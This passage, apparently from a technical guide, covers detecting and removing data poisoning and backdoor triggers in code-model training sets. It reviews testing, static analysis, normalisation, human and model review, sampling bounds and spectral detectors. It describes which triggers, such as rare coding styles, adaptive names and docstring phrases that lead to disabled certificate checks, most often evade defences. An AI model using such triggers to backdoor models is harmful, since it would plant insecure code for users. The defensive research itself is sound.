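Running tests finds code that does the wrong thing. Tests would catch much of Poison Fountain's broken logic, but functions in scraped datasets rarely come with them. Fuzzing, which runs code on many generated inputs and checks for failures, is a partial substitute. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) cites Google's estimate that preparing one piece of code for fuzzing by hand typically takes several hours. At three hours each, 2,000 functions would take 6,000 hours.

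Even unlimited testing would not find most triggers. Let s be a function and s′ the same function with a trigger added. A test consists of an input x and an expected result y, and s passes if s(x) = y. If the trigger leaves behaviour unchanged, then

s′(x) = s(x) for every x

so s′ passes exactly the tests that s passes. Better tests don't help, because no input separates the two versions. The variable "marmalade" never affects what a function returns.

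Tests also skip comments and docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside functions. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) gives the example of a trigger phrase in a docstring that makes a model write code with certificate checks switched off. Such code still connects to the server, so an ordinary test of the connection would pass. Some more specialized checks also miss docstrings. One method masks each statement in turn and measures how much the model's confidence changes. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) left this method out of its case study because the method assumes that triggers are in statements, and the study's triggers, which a language model wrote, were in docstrings.

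### Static analysis and malware scanning

Static analysis examines code without running it. An analyser can flag known weaknesses, such as disabled certificate checks, as well as unreachable statements and unused variables. It can find the insecure code an attacker wants a model to learn, even when the trigger itself looks harmless. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that static analysis combined with code review can remove dead-code triggers. An analyser would probably also flag the variable "marmalade" if nothing in the function used it, but it would have nothing to flag if the prankster had renamed a working variable instead.

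Static analysers also raise many false alarms. D2A, a vulnerability dataset, takes its labels from static-analysis warnings that disappear after a bug fix. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) checked 70 of D2A's "vulnerable" functions by hand and found that only 28.6% of the labels were right. More than 97% of the warnings in D2A belonged to the analyser's least reliable class.

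False alarms do less harm in a reference set, because the developer can drop a flagged function and draw another. But security-related code probably triggers more warnings than other code, so dropping everything flagged could shrink the login and cryptography groups that the developer had deliberately enlarged. Each replacement should therefore come from the same group as the function it replaces.

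A malware scan like the one in StarCoder2's pipeline is worth running before executing any of the code, mainly to protect the developer's machines. It won't detect a trigger in an ordinary function, because the trigger matches no malware signature.

### Rewriting code into one form

Normalisation rewrites all code into a standard form so that a trigger disappears even if nobody has found it. Renaming every variable by number would turn "marmalade" into something like "var7". The 100 poisoned functions would still have the description "Makes tea", but the model would no longer have a distinctive name to connect with it. If the added variable is unused, the model could still learn its presence as a pattern, so the developer should remove unused variables as well.

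Ye and colleagues tested triggers that survive renaming. These triggers replace a common way of writing code with a rare but equivalent one, such as an unusual layout for a loop. Formatters such as Black and Prettier don't change these choices. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on all four of the study's main tasks. Both automated detectors and human readers had more trouble finding these triggers than older kinds.

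In one experiment, Ye and colleagues trained CodeBERT on Devign with a rare "for" loop layout as the trigger. They then enforced different styles on the data before training. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Style enforced | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.32 | 89.09 | 93.72 |
| A different "for" loop layout | 5.21 | 7.15 | 8.99 |
| "While" loops, treated as an unrelated style | 86.15 | 88.95 | 93.60 |
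| The trigger's own layout | 96.55 | 99.23 | 99.98 |

Enforcing a different layout worked because it removed the visible difference between poisoned and clean loops. Accuracy also returned to about the level of an unpoisoned model.

The last two rows are harder to explain. Converting every "for" loop into a "while" loop should have removed the trigger, so the tool presumably converted only loops with an ordinary layout. Enforcing the trigger's layout should have put the trigger into clean samples too and so weakened its link to the attacker's label. In another experiment in the study, average attack success fell below 50% once 60% of clean samples contained the trigger. Ye and colleagues say only that enforcement multiplies the triggers.

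The same trigger's success rate at 1% poisoning also varies between 58.56% and 86.32% across the paper's tables, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. The drop from 89% to 7% is far too large to dismiss as this kind of variation, but it comes from one trigger, one model and one dataset.

A developer who doesn't know the trigger has to normalise every kind of style an attacker might use. Ye and colleagues list 25 patterns of nine types, including naming, variable declarations and loops, and say that many more are possible. An attacker can also combine two patterns. The researchers tested nine pairs by showing the backdoored model only one pattern from each. In eight pairs, removing the weaker pattern reduced average attack success by less than five percentage points. Removing the stronger one reduced it by 39 to 69 points.

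Language models can rewrite code without a list of styles. Ye and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-4o and versions of DeepSeek, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, 100 poisoned samples for each kind of attack. On average, rewriting disrupted 63.45% of the style triggers and 97.03% of the inserted ones (95.1% for added name fragments, 97.4% for adaptive names and 98.6% for dead code). On style triggers, Llama 3 did best, at 76.67%, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did worst, at 48.17%, although the paper's text describes that Qwen model as the most effective of the ten.

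These figures measure how many triggers disappeared from samples, so they don't show whether a model trained on the rewritten code would still have a backdoor. If a corpus contained 1,000 samples with style triggers, a 63.45% disruption rate would leave about 365 with their triggers intact, more than the 250 documents that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. Newer models may do better, but Ye and colleagues found no simple relation between a model's size and its success.

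They consider rewriting millions of samples too expensive for routine use. Rewriting a reference set of 2,000 would be cheap, but it causes other problems:

- A detector that learns from normalised code may find ordinary names and styles suspicious, so the corpus needs the same treatment.
- A completion model repaired with renamed code may start suggesting names such as "var7".
- Code rewritten by a language model is partly generated code, with the risks that brings.

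The developer should therefore keep the original samples and use the normalised copies only where the defence can handle them.

### Wrong labels without an attacker

Repairing a vulnerability detector requires correctly labelled functions, and the labels in public datasets are often wrong. Most large datasets start with commits that fixed a reported vulnerability. When such a commit changed a function, they label the earlier version as vulnerable, and they treat the remaining functions as safe.

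A fix to zstd, a compression library, led to wrong labels in BigVul, a widely used dataset. The fix changed four functions, so BigVul labels all four vulnerable, but only one change affected what the program did when it ran. The other three added debugging messages. Zhang and Chen ran the old and new versions and traced the fault to a single function.

Croft and colleagues found 32 wrong labels in a sample of 70 "vulnerable" BigVul functions. Fifteen of the errors came from misidentified fixes. Another nine functions had changed only to accommodate a fix elsewhere, and eight had changed for unrelated reasons, such as reformatting. When the researchers rescored their detectors against corrected labels, precision fell by 29% on Devign, 50% on BigVul and 80% on D2A.

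Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, had three people judge 50 functions from each of several datasets, and took some further figures from an earlier audit. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, examined how far anyone can judge a function in isolation, and Zhang and Chen report their counts from 100 functions per dataset. The table gives the percentage of "vulnerable" labels that each audit found correct:

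| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80 | 24 | 47 |
| BigVul | 54.3 | 25 (earlier audit) | 39 |
| DiverseVul | – | 60 (earlier audit) | 65 |
| SVEN, labelled by hand | – | 94 | – |
| PrimeVul | – | 86 or 92, depending on the labelling rule | – |

The results for Devign differ mainly because the audits used different standards. Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed lines were relevant to the reported vulnerability and counted unclear cases as correct. Ding and colleagues asked whether the function itself was vulnerable. They also note that Devign's annotators judged whole commits, and every changed function then received its commit's label.

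EliBadCode's retraining would need about 2,200 Devign samples, of which roughly 1,000 would be labeled "vulnerable". Between 200 and 760 of those labels would be wrong, depending on the standard used to judge them.

Some errors would remain even if everyone used the same standard. Risse and colleagues found that people can almost never decide whether a function is vulnerable without seeing how the rest of the program calls it. A function that copies data without checking its length may be safe if every caller checks the length first.

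Running the whole program can settle some of these cases. Zhang and Chen had an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.0, rebuild old versions of programs and look for inputs that exposed the reported flaws. It then ran the same input on the code before and after the fix. To reject a label after a failed search, the agent had to show that the disputed code had run and explain why the function was not at fault. Of 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, the audit confirmed 57.2%, rejected 19.0% and left 22.3% undecided. The agent could not test the remaining 1.5%.

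The resulting release contains 15,890 distinct functions with confirmed vulnerabilities, so it is a good source of "vulnerable" samples. But these functions are no less likely to be poisoned than the public code they came from.

All these audits check only functions labelled vulnerable, but an attacker who wants a detector to pass defective code would put the backdoor trigger in samples labelled safe. Safe labels are harder to check because no test can prove that a function has no flaws. Zhang and Chen kept each existing "safe" label unless it conflicted with a label on a matching function.

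Checking for functions with conflicting labels takes little effort. After removing comments and standardizing spacing, Zhang and Chen found that 2,707 of 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable also appeared with a "safe" label, mostly in a different dataset. Stricter labelling rules also help. PrimeVul labels a function vulnerable only if it was the only one the fix changed, or if the official description of the vulnerability points to it. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) describes CleanVul, a dataset for which a language model scored changes from 0 to 4 on how likely they were to fix a vulnerability.

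### SWE-bench, a human-checked set that failed

Human review does not guarantee a sound dataset. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of programming problems taken from real GitHub issues. A model writes a fix, and tests check whether it works. To build it, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 candidate problems in 2024, with three experts independently checking each one, and kept 500.

In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to stop using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests accepted only a particular implementation; one required a function name that the problem description never mentioned.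 In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the audited problems for being hard to solve. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, since a model tends to pass those. Lenient tests are more dangerous for a reference set because they let bad code in, whereas strict ones mostly discard good code.

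OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 public tasks for closer review. Nobody reviewed the other 445 in the same depth, so the estimate may be low. The audit found lenient tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

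Both OpenAI audits show how much a careful review can miss, although neither looked for poison. Repeated failures by strong models helped to expose the flaws in SWE-bench Verified. Normal use does not test a reference set in this way, because a bad sample may cause no visible failure.

### Review by a language model

A language model can compare a function with its description, which compilers and ordinary static analysers don't do. It would probably notice if a function described as sorting invoices did something unrelated. The audits of labels and benchmarks give some idea of how reliable model reviewers are.

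Zhang and Chen reviewed 581 of their agent's decisions without knowing what it had decided. Depending on the dataset, they supported 90% to 92% of its confirmations and 92.6% to 99% of its rejections. The agent also agreed with a human audit by Risse and colleagues on 71 of 92 BigVul functions, or 77%. Another human audit, by Croft and colleagues, agreed with Risse and colleagues at the same rate on the 70 functions that both had checked.

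In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI's agents and a supervising researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. The two groups differed most on lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

These agents could run code and investigate each case at length, so a model that only reads each case quickly may do worse. The figures are also for accidental mistakes, and a model that finds those well may still miss a trigger designed to look like an ordinary style choice. The developer could estimate the model's recall on triggers by adding several kinds of harmless ones to a copy of the reference set and counting how many it flags.

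### An order for the checks

The malware scan should come before any step that runs code, and that code should still run in an isolated environment. Normalisation should come last because it erases odd names and styles that an earlier check might flag. At every step, the developer should record why a sample failed, since several rejections from one repository may point to a larger problem there.

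| Step | What it can find or remove | What it leaves undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parse the code and compare labels on identical functions | Damaged files and contradictory labels | Well-formed triggers and labels that are consistently wrong |
| 2. Scan for malware | Known malicious programs | New malware, triggers and insecure code |
| 3. Run static analysis | Known weaknesses, dead code and unused variables | Triggers in working names, style or docstrings |
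| 4. Compile and test in isolation | Wrong behaviour that the tests cover | Every trigger that leaves behaviour unchanged |
| 5. Have a language model compare code with its label or description | Clear mismatches | Plausible wrong labels and faults that depend on missing context |
| 6. Normalise a copy | Triggers in names and in the styles it rewrites | Triggers in other styles, and wrong labels |

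## Human review and sample size

In the last check, people read the samples. Most of the poison left by this stage will be subtle, such as a renamed variable that the program uses or a rare but valid way of writing a loop. Studies suggest that human reviewers find dead code easily but miss many of the subtler triggers. They probably miss even more when poison is rare.

### What reviewers catch in code

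Yang and colleagues had three software engineers, each with at least four years of Python experience, look for poisoned functions. They explained data poisoning and backdoors to the engineers but did not describe the triggers. Each engineer read three sets of 375 functions, one for each kind of trigger:

| Kind of trigger | Average share caught | Average time for the set |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed piece of dead code | 100% | 44 minutes |
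| Dead code that varies by a grammar | 88.89% | 67 minutes |
| Adaptive names | 4.45% | 126 minutes |

The individual results fit 15 poisoned functions in each set. With adaptive names, one engineer found none of them and the other two found one each. Those two seem to have flagged 20 and 23 functions, so they could have expected to find about one by guessing. (The paper gives them false positive rates of 95% or more, which makes sense only as the share of flagged functions that were clean.)

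In interviews afterwards, one engineer said they noticed the same exception-handling statement three times and then used the editor's search to find every copy. Searching did not work for dead code that varied, so another engineer had to reread the functions. With adaptive names, the first engineer found no pattern and flagged messy code instead.

The perfect score for fixed dead code therefore depended partly on repetition. A reference set with only one or two poisoned samples would give a reviewer little repetition to notice. The developer can compensate by searching the whole training corpus for anything odd in the reference set. A reviewer may ignore a single function named "marmalade", but a search of the corpus would find 100 of them, all described as "Makes tea".

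Ye and colleagues ran a larger study, with 20 participants who had computer science backgrounds. Ten of them had learned about backdoors in image models and the other ten about backdoors in language models. Everyone reviewed 450 code samples, 50 for each of nine triggers, six of which were rare coding styles. The table gives the percentage of poisoned samples that each group caught:

| Kind of trigger | Group briefed on images | Group briefed on language |
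|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 92 | 100 |
| Adaptive names | 58 | 75 |
| Added name fragment | 50 | 67 |
| Rare coding style | 42 | 50 |

The paper's sample counts are inconsistent. According to the paper, 25% of each set of 50, or 10 samples, contained a trigger, but 10 is 20% of 50. All the rates are close to multiples of 1/12, so there were probably 12 poisoned samples for each trigger. In that case, each gap between the two groups is one or two samples.

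Each rate also reflects a majority vote of ten people, which can differ a lot from what one person would catch. If each reviewer had a 40% chance of spotting a given sample, at least six of the ten would spot it only 17% of the time. With a 70% chance each, that would rise to 85%.

Both studies used adaptive names from the same attack, but the groups of ten caught 58% and 75% of them, while the three engineers caught 4.45%. Voting may explain some of this difference. The proportion of poisoned samples may also have contributed, since it was about a quarter in the larger study and 4% in the smaller one.

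### What labellers catch in images

The most detailed study of human review used images. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) recruited 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies. The researchers made 16 sets of 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and poisoned 10% of each set, using a different attack for each. Three professionals inspected each set, deciding whether each picture was clean and matched its label. Nobody inspected more than one set.

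| What the attack changed | Number of attacks | Poisoned images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.33% |
| Label and content | 10 | 10.8% |
| Content only | 5 | Over 86% |

The labellers also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures. Someone flagging a tenth of the pictures at random would miss about 90% of the poisoned ones, so the labellers did little better than chance when only the content had changed.

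Suppose a labeller with these error rates reviews 1,000 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, and discards everything suspicious. If the attack changed both labels and content, about 11 of the 829 pictures left are poisoned, or 1.3%. If it changed only the content, about 86 of the 904 left are poisoned, or 9.5%. In the second case, the developer would lose nearly a tenth of the clean pictures and barely reduce the poisoned share from the original 10%.

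Zeng and colleagues left open whether people would do better with larger pictures. A newer experiment in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) suggests they may not. Twenty participants learned what triggers typically look like and then tried to pick the one poisoned picture out of five. They did no better than chance, although two of the three datasets had high-resolution pictures.

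These results carry over to code only in part. A reviewer would notice an unrelated description on a function that sorts invoices as easily as almost anyone would notice a picture of a cat labeled "truck". But Risse and colleagues found that people can rarely tell from a function alone whether it is vulnerable, so a false "safe" label is much harder to catch. Code-completion datasets have no separate labels to check.

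Changes to code are visible, whereas a change to a picture can be too faint to see. But a reviewer may still struggle to recognize malicious changes, because clean code is also full of odd names and unusual coding habits.

### Why rare poison is easier to miss

When people search for things such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The paper cites experiments in which making targets rarer raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

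Professional experience did not reliably reduce this bias. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that radiologists and security officers are also susceptible to it, and cites a simulated baggage search in which misses quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

None of these experiments involved reading code, and Caruso and colleagues included only studies in which at least 1% of trials had a target. The pattern of results also suggests that published estimates of the effect may be too high. Still, the 50% recall measured when a quarter of the samples were poisoned is probably optimistic for a set in which only one in a thousand is poisoned.

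### How many poisoned samples to expect

Suppose a share p of the code in some source is poisoned, and the developer draws n samples at random. Each sample has a probability of 1 − p of being clean, so

chance that all n samples are clean = (1 − p)ⁿ

The same formula shows what a clean review says about the source. If perfect reviewers read all n samples and find no poison, p is probably small. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which they would find nothing only 5% of the time:

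(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Real reviewers catch only a share s of the poison. The probability that a random sample is poisoned and gets caught is then ps, which takes the place of p in the first equation:

p ≈ 3/(ns)

If reviewers find no poison in 2,000 samples, the upper bound on the share of poisoned samples in the source is 0.15% when they catch all poison, 0.3% when they catch half, and 3.4% when they catch 4.45%. Reviewers who catch only 4.45% could therefore find nothing in a source where one sample in 30 is poisoned. These bounds apply only if someone has investigated every flagged sample and shown it to be a false alarm.

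The bound describes the source, but the developer also needs to know how much poison is likely to remain in the reference set. After a review, a sample is a problem only if it was poisoned and the reviewers missed it, which has a probability of p(1 − s). For 2,000 samples and reviewers who catch half:

| Poisoned share of the source | Expected poisoned samples | Chance of none | Expected after review | Chance of none after review |
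|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | Practically zero | 10 | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 13.5% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 82% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.001% | 0.02 | 98% | 0.01 | 99% |

In the first row, the ten poisoned samples left after review make up about 0.5% of the set, the contamination level that disabled KillBadCode. The developer would need a cleaner source, because even reviewers who caught 90% of the poisoned samples would leave about two. In the last row, the set is very probably clean before review. Review makes the most difference for sets between these extremes.

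A review of 2,000 samples cannot show that the whole corpus is free of rare poison. To establish with 95% confidence that at most 0.001% of the corpus is poisoned, perfect reviewers would have to read 300,000 samples and find no poison.

The formulas also assume that the developer draws each sample independently. Suppose the 2,000 functions come from 40 projects, and an attacker poisons whole projects at a time. The developer then has only 40 independent draws, and even if a perfect review finds nothing, about 7% of projects could still be poisoned.

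### When the poison is all in one place

A low overall poisoning rate can hide a high rate in one part of the corpus. The corpus in the sampling example has 6,452,446 functions, including 16,000 Ruby functions that handle logins in Rails. If an attacker poisons 2% of those Rails functions, or 320 of them, and nothing else, only 0.005% of the corpus is poisoned. A random sample of 2,000 functions from the corpus then has a 91% chance of being entirely clean.

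But the developer may have deliberately taken more samples from this group. If 200 of the samples are Rails logins, the chance that they are all clean is 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8%, and the expected number of poisoned samples is four. A developer using the overall rate of 0.005% would estimate the chance of at least one poisoned sample among the 200 at about 1%, when it is actually over 98%.

It makes more sense to apply the formulas to each group separately than to take fewer Rails samples, which would leave login code poorly covered. Even if perfect reviewers found nothing in the 200 Rails samples, the bound for that group would be 1.5%, ten times the bound for the whole set.

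### Making review more reliable

A second reviewer is the most obvious improvement. If two people each catch half of the poison and their misses are unrelated, together they catch

1 − (1 − s)² = 1 − 0.5² = 75%

A third reviewer would raise this to 87.5%. In the 1% example, one reviewer would leave ten of the 20 poisoned samples, two would leave five, and three would leave two or three.

In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same things. If half of the poisoned samples are obvious and the other half look normal to everyone, a whole team catches 50%, the same as one reviewer. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the three engineers together found at most two of the 15 functions with adaptive names. Reviewers with different backgrounds, such as a security specialist and someone who knows the framework well, may miss fewer of the same samples.

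The reviewers should work separately, and the developer should remove a sample if any of them has doubts. Under a majority rule, a sample that two out of five reviewers doubted would stay in the set. Removing on any doubt rejects more clean samples, but the developer can replace them. The main danger is that reviewers, like the engineer who flagged messy code, will reject everything that looks untidy and leave a set that no longer represents the corpus.

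Seeded test cases are samples with a harmless trigger or a wrong label that the developer secretly adds before the review. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at airports, mandatory in many countries, that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells the screener afterwards.

Their own experiments suggest that seeding can improve performance as well as measure it. Participants searched for a rare letter among similar ones. Mixing in extra trials that always contained a target helped them find more of the rare targets in the other trials, raising the share found from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment. However, when participants searched for two letters and the extra trials contained only one, they got no better at finding the other. Seeds made only of dead code would therefore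 probably not help reviewers find strange names or rare coding styles.

Evidence on which method works better is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempted remedies, including having two people search together. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having a second person screen.

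Seeds also let the developer estimate s. If the reviewers catch 50 of 100 seeds, the 95% range for their recall is about 40% to 60%. With the lower figure, a review of 2,000 samples that finds no real poison gives a bound of 3/(2,000 × 0.4), or 0.375%. The estimate of s applies only to triggers about as hard to spot as the seeds, so the developer should also record the results for each kind of trigger separately.

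The developer must remove every seed before anyone uses the set, because any seed left in is a poisoned sample. They should keep a list of the seeds with their hashes and check the final set against it.

### What a review costs

The engineers in the study by Yang and colleagues spent an average of 7 to 20 seconds on each function, depending on the trigger. At 20 seconds per function, one person could skim 2,000 functions in about 11 hours, but the engineers missed nearly all of the adaptive names at that pace.

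A careful reviewer also has to compare the function with its label or description and look up anything odd in the corpus. The estimate below allows two minutes for this. It assumes two reviewers who make mistakes independently and each wrongly flag 9.13% of clean samples, the rate for images. Together they would remove about 17% of the clean samples, so the developer starts with 2,450 to end up with 2,000.

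| Task | Assumptions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the seeds | 100 seeds, 10 minutes each | 17 |
| Read the samples | 2 reviewers, 2,550 samples each including seeds, 2 minutes a sample | 170 |
| Investigate flagged samples | About 430 samples, 5 minutes each | 36 |
| Total | | About 220 |

The estimated review time is a third of the 670 hours it would take to commission 2,000 new functions. It depends mostly on reading speed. At five minutes a sample, reading alone would take 425 hours. The estimate leaves out proper checks of vulnerability labels.

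Extra reviewers are most useful in the groups that attackers are most likely to target. If 2% of the Rails login functions are poisoned and two reviewers each catch half of the poisoned samples, the 200 samples from that group have a 37% chance of being entirely clean after review. A third reviewer would raise this to 61% for less than seven hours of extra reading, provided that the three do not all miss the same samples.

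## Selecting a clean subset by algorithm

A careful human review of 2,000 functions takes about 220 hours and can still miss the subtlest poison. An algorithm can instead search the whole training corpus for samples that are very probably clean, a process Zeng and colleagues call sifting.

A sifter may discard nearly all the clean code but must let in almost no poison, whereas a detector should catch as much poison as possible without discarding much clean code.

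Suppose a corpus of 100,000 functions includes 1,000 poisoned ones, and the developer needs 2,000 clean ones. A detector with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate leaves 94,250 functions, 200 of them poisoned, so a random draw of 2,000 from these contains about four poisoned functions. A perfect sifter would pick 2,000 clean functions and reject the poisoned ones along with the other 97,000 clean ones. Its false positive rate of 98% would be far too high for cleaning a corpus, but it is harmless here because the developer needs only 2,000 functions.

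Many detectors give each sample a suspicion score, so a developer can use one as a sifter by keeping the samples with the lowest scores. This works only if poison is rare among those samples, whereas detector designers care mostly about the samples with the highest scores.

### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced one of the most widely used detectors, originally for images. It takes a model trained on the suspect data and works as follows, separately for each class:

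1. Record R(x), the list of numbers with which the model represents each sample x internally.
2. Subtract the average representation R̄ from each one.
3. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector v, the direction along which the samples spread out most.
4. Score each sample by its squared projection on that direction: τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times as many as the developer expects to be poisoned.

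The method relies on how a model learns a backdoor. The trigger alone can predict the attacker's label, so training should make it prominent in the model's representations. The representations of poisoned samples then differ from those of other samples in a common direction.

Suppose a model represents each function with two numbers. Four clean functions are at (1, 0), four are at (−1, 0), and two poisoned ones are at (0, 10). The average is (0, 2), so subtracting it puts the clean functions at (1, −2) and (−1, −2) and the poisoned ones at (0, 8). The functions vary most along the second number, so v = (0, 1). Each clean function scores 4 and each poisoned one scores 64.

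Now suppose the clean functions vary more and are at (5, 0) and (−5, 0). The widest spread is along the first number, so each clean function scores 25 and each poisoned one scores 0. A developer who kept the lowest-scoring functions would pick the two poisoned ones first. Adding the squared projection on the direction with the second-widest spread corrects this, because clean functions then score 29 and poisoned ones score 64.

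Clean code varies a lot, which may be why researchers who adapted the method to code got better results with ten or more directions than with one.

### Tuning the method for code

Le and colleagues varied the number of directions, k, in their study of spectral signatures, published in October 2025 and retitled *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* in 2026. They also varied the model that supplied the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5) and the share of data removed (10% or 15%). They tried 28 combinations in each of nine attack scenarios, retraining the model on the remaining data and measuring the attack again.

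Earlier work usually set k to 10 and removed 1.5 times the poisoned share. In four scenarios, including all three with 1% poison, this setting and the best one both reduced attack success to zero. The other five gave these attack success rates, in per cent:

| Kind of trigger | Poisoned share | Usual setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5 | 98.25 | 28.07 |
| Fixed | 10 | 100 | 42.11 |
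| Grammatical | 5 | 100 | 4.29 |
| Grammatical | 10 | 100 | 99.02 |
| Adaptive | 10 | 38.95 | 13.68 |

The paper reports that the usual setting was suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, and that better settings reduced attack success by an average of 41.67 percentage points. That average seems to include a scenario in which attack success was zero under both settings. Over the five scenarios in the table, the average reduction is 50 points.

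A developer should not expect to match these results, because the researchers chose the best setting for each scenario after measuring the attack, which requires knowing the trigger. They may also have used few test samples, since 3 successes in 70 would give 4.29%.

A developer who doesn't know the poisoning rate risks less by choosing a large k. With 1% poison, attack success after the defence averaged 97.8% for settings with k below 10 and 10.8% for settings with k of 10 or more. The paper recommends a small k for heavier poisoning, but the advantage was only 6.4 points at 5% poison and 1.5 points at 10%, and the confidence intervals overlap.

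The study also asked which cheap measure best predicts whether the attack will still work after retraining. Recall did poorly. Its rank correlation with defensive success was 0.31, where 1 would mean that both put the settings in the same order. The share of the remaining data that is clean did better, at 0.76. This share is the purity that matters in sifting. If a share p of the corpus is poisoned and the filter removes a share q of all samples with recall r, then

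purity = 1 − p(1 − r)/(1 − q)

When p and q are fixed, purity rises whenever recall does, so both measures rank the settings in the same order. Much of purity's advantage must therefore come from pooling scenarios with different amounts of poison. At 1% poison, the correlations were 0.86 for recall and 0.87 for purity. At 5% and 10%, the paper reports about 0.57 for purity and almost zero for recall, which is hard to explain from the formula unless most recalls were nearly the same.

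In a further test with 1% poison, attacks still succeeded on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, even though more than 99.9% of the remaining data was clean in every run. Raising k from 10 to 50 reduced attack success from 25% to 12.5% for adaptive triggers and from 100% to 50% for grammatical ones, but success stayed at 100% for fixed ones. These rates are all multiples of 12.5%, so they may come from as few as eight test inputs. If the training set had about 250,000 functions, roughly 100 poisoned ones remained in the grammatical case and 200 in the fixed case.

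The same filter looks better for a developer who wants only a reference set. In the grammatical case, 99.957% of the data left after filtering was clean, so a random draw of 2,000 functions from it has a 42% chance of containing no poison. Without the filter, the chance would be practically zero.

### Activation clustering and poison without a trigger

Activation clustering also uses the model's internal activity, but it groups the samples instead of scoring them. The developer runs the training samples through the model, records the activity of its last hidden layer for each sample, compresses each record to a few numbers, and uses an algorithm to cluster the records into two groups. One group should contain the samples that the model classifies by their real features, and the other those that it classifies by the trigger.

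Activation clustering splits samples into two groups even when none are poisoned. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested four versions of the algorithm on three models that write Python from descriptions. On a clean dataset, one version wrongly flagged 61% of the samples as poisoned and another flagged 1%.

The poison in this study had no trigger. The attacker kept the task description and replaced the secure code with insecure code that did the same job. The training sets had about 1,200 samples, of which 5% to 20% were poisoned. The best F1 score was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering, both when 20% of the samples were poisoned.

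With CodeBERT at that rate, spectral signatures caught only 2% of the poisoned samples. The filter removed clean samples much more often than poisoned ones, so the poisoned share of the data rose from 20% to about 22%. Semgrep, a static analyser, did better. At 5% poison, it caught 35 of 60 poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. Removing everything it flagged would reduce the poisoned share to 2.3%.

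The failure makes sense, since there is no trigger to stand out in the model's representations. But the datasets were small, and Improta notes that CodeBERT generated poor code in these tests, so its representations may have been unusually weak.

### Detectors on rare coding styles

People and rewriting tools struggled with rare coding styles, and Ye and colleagues found that detectors do too. They tested activation clustering, spectral signatures and two newer methods, BadActs and DAN, with 10% of the data poisoned. On average, the four methods caught 18.39% of the style triggers with CodeT5 and 21.14% with StarCoder. For inserted triggers such as dead code, the averages were between 52% and 66%.

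The table shows the results for style triggers, in per cent. I calculated the poisoned share of the kept data from the other two columns. Before filtering, 10% of the data was poisoned.

| Detector | CodeT5: poison caught | CodeT5: clean flagged | CodeT5: poison in kept data | StarCoder: poison caught | StarCoder: clean flagged | StarCoder: poison in kept data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 16.1 | 23.2 | 10.8 | 48.4 | 26.5 | 7.2 |
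| Spectral signatures | 19.5 | 4.1 | 8.5 | 30.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 |
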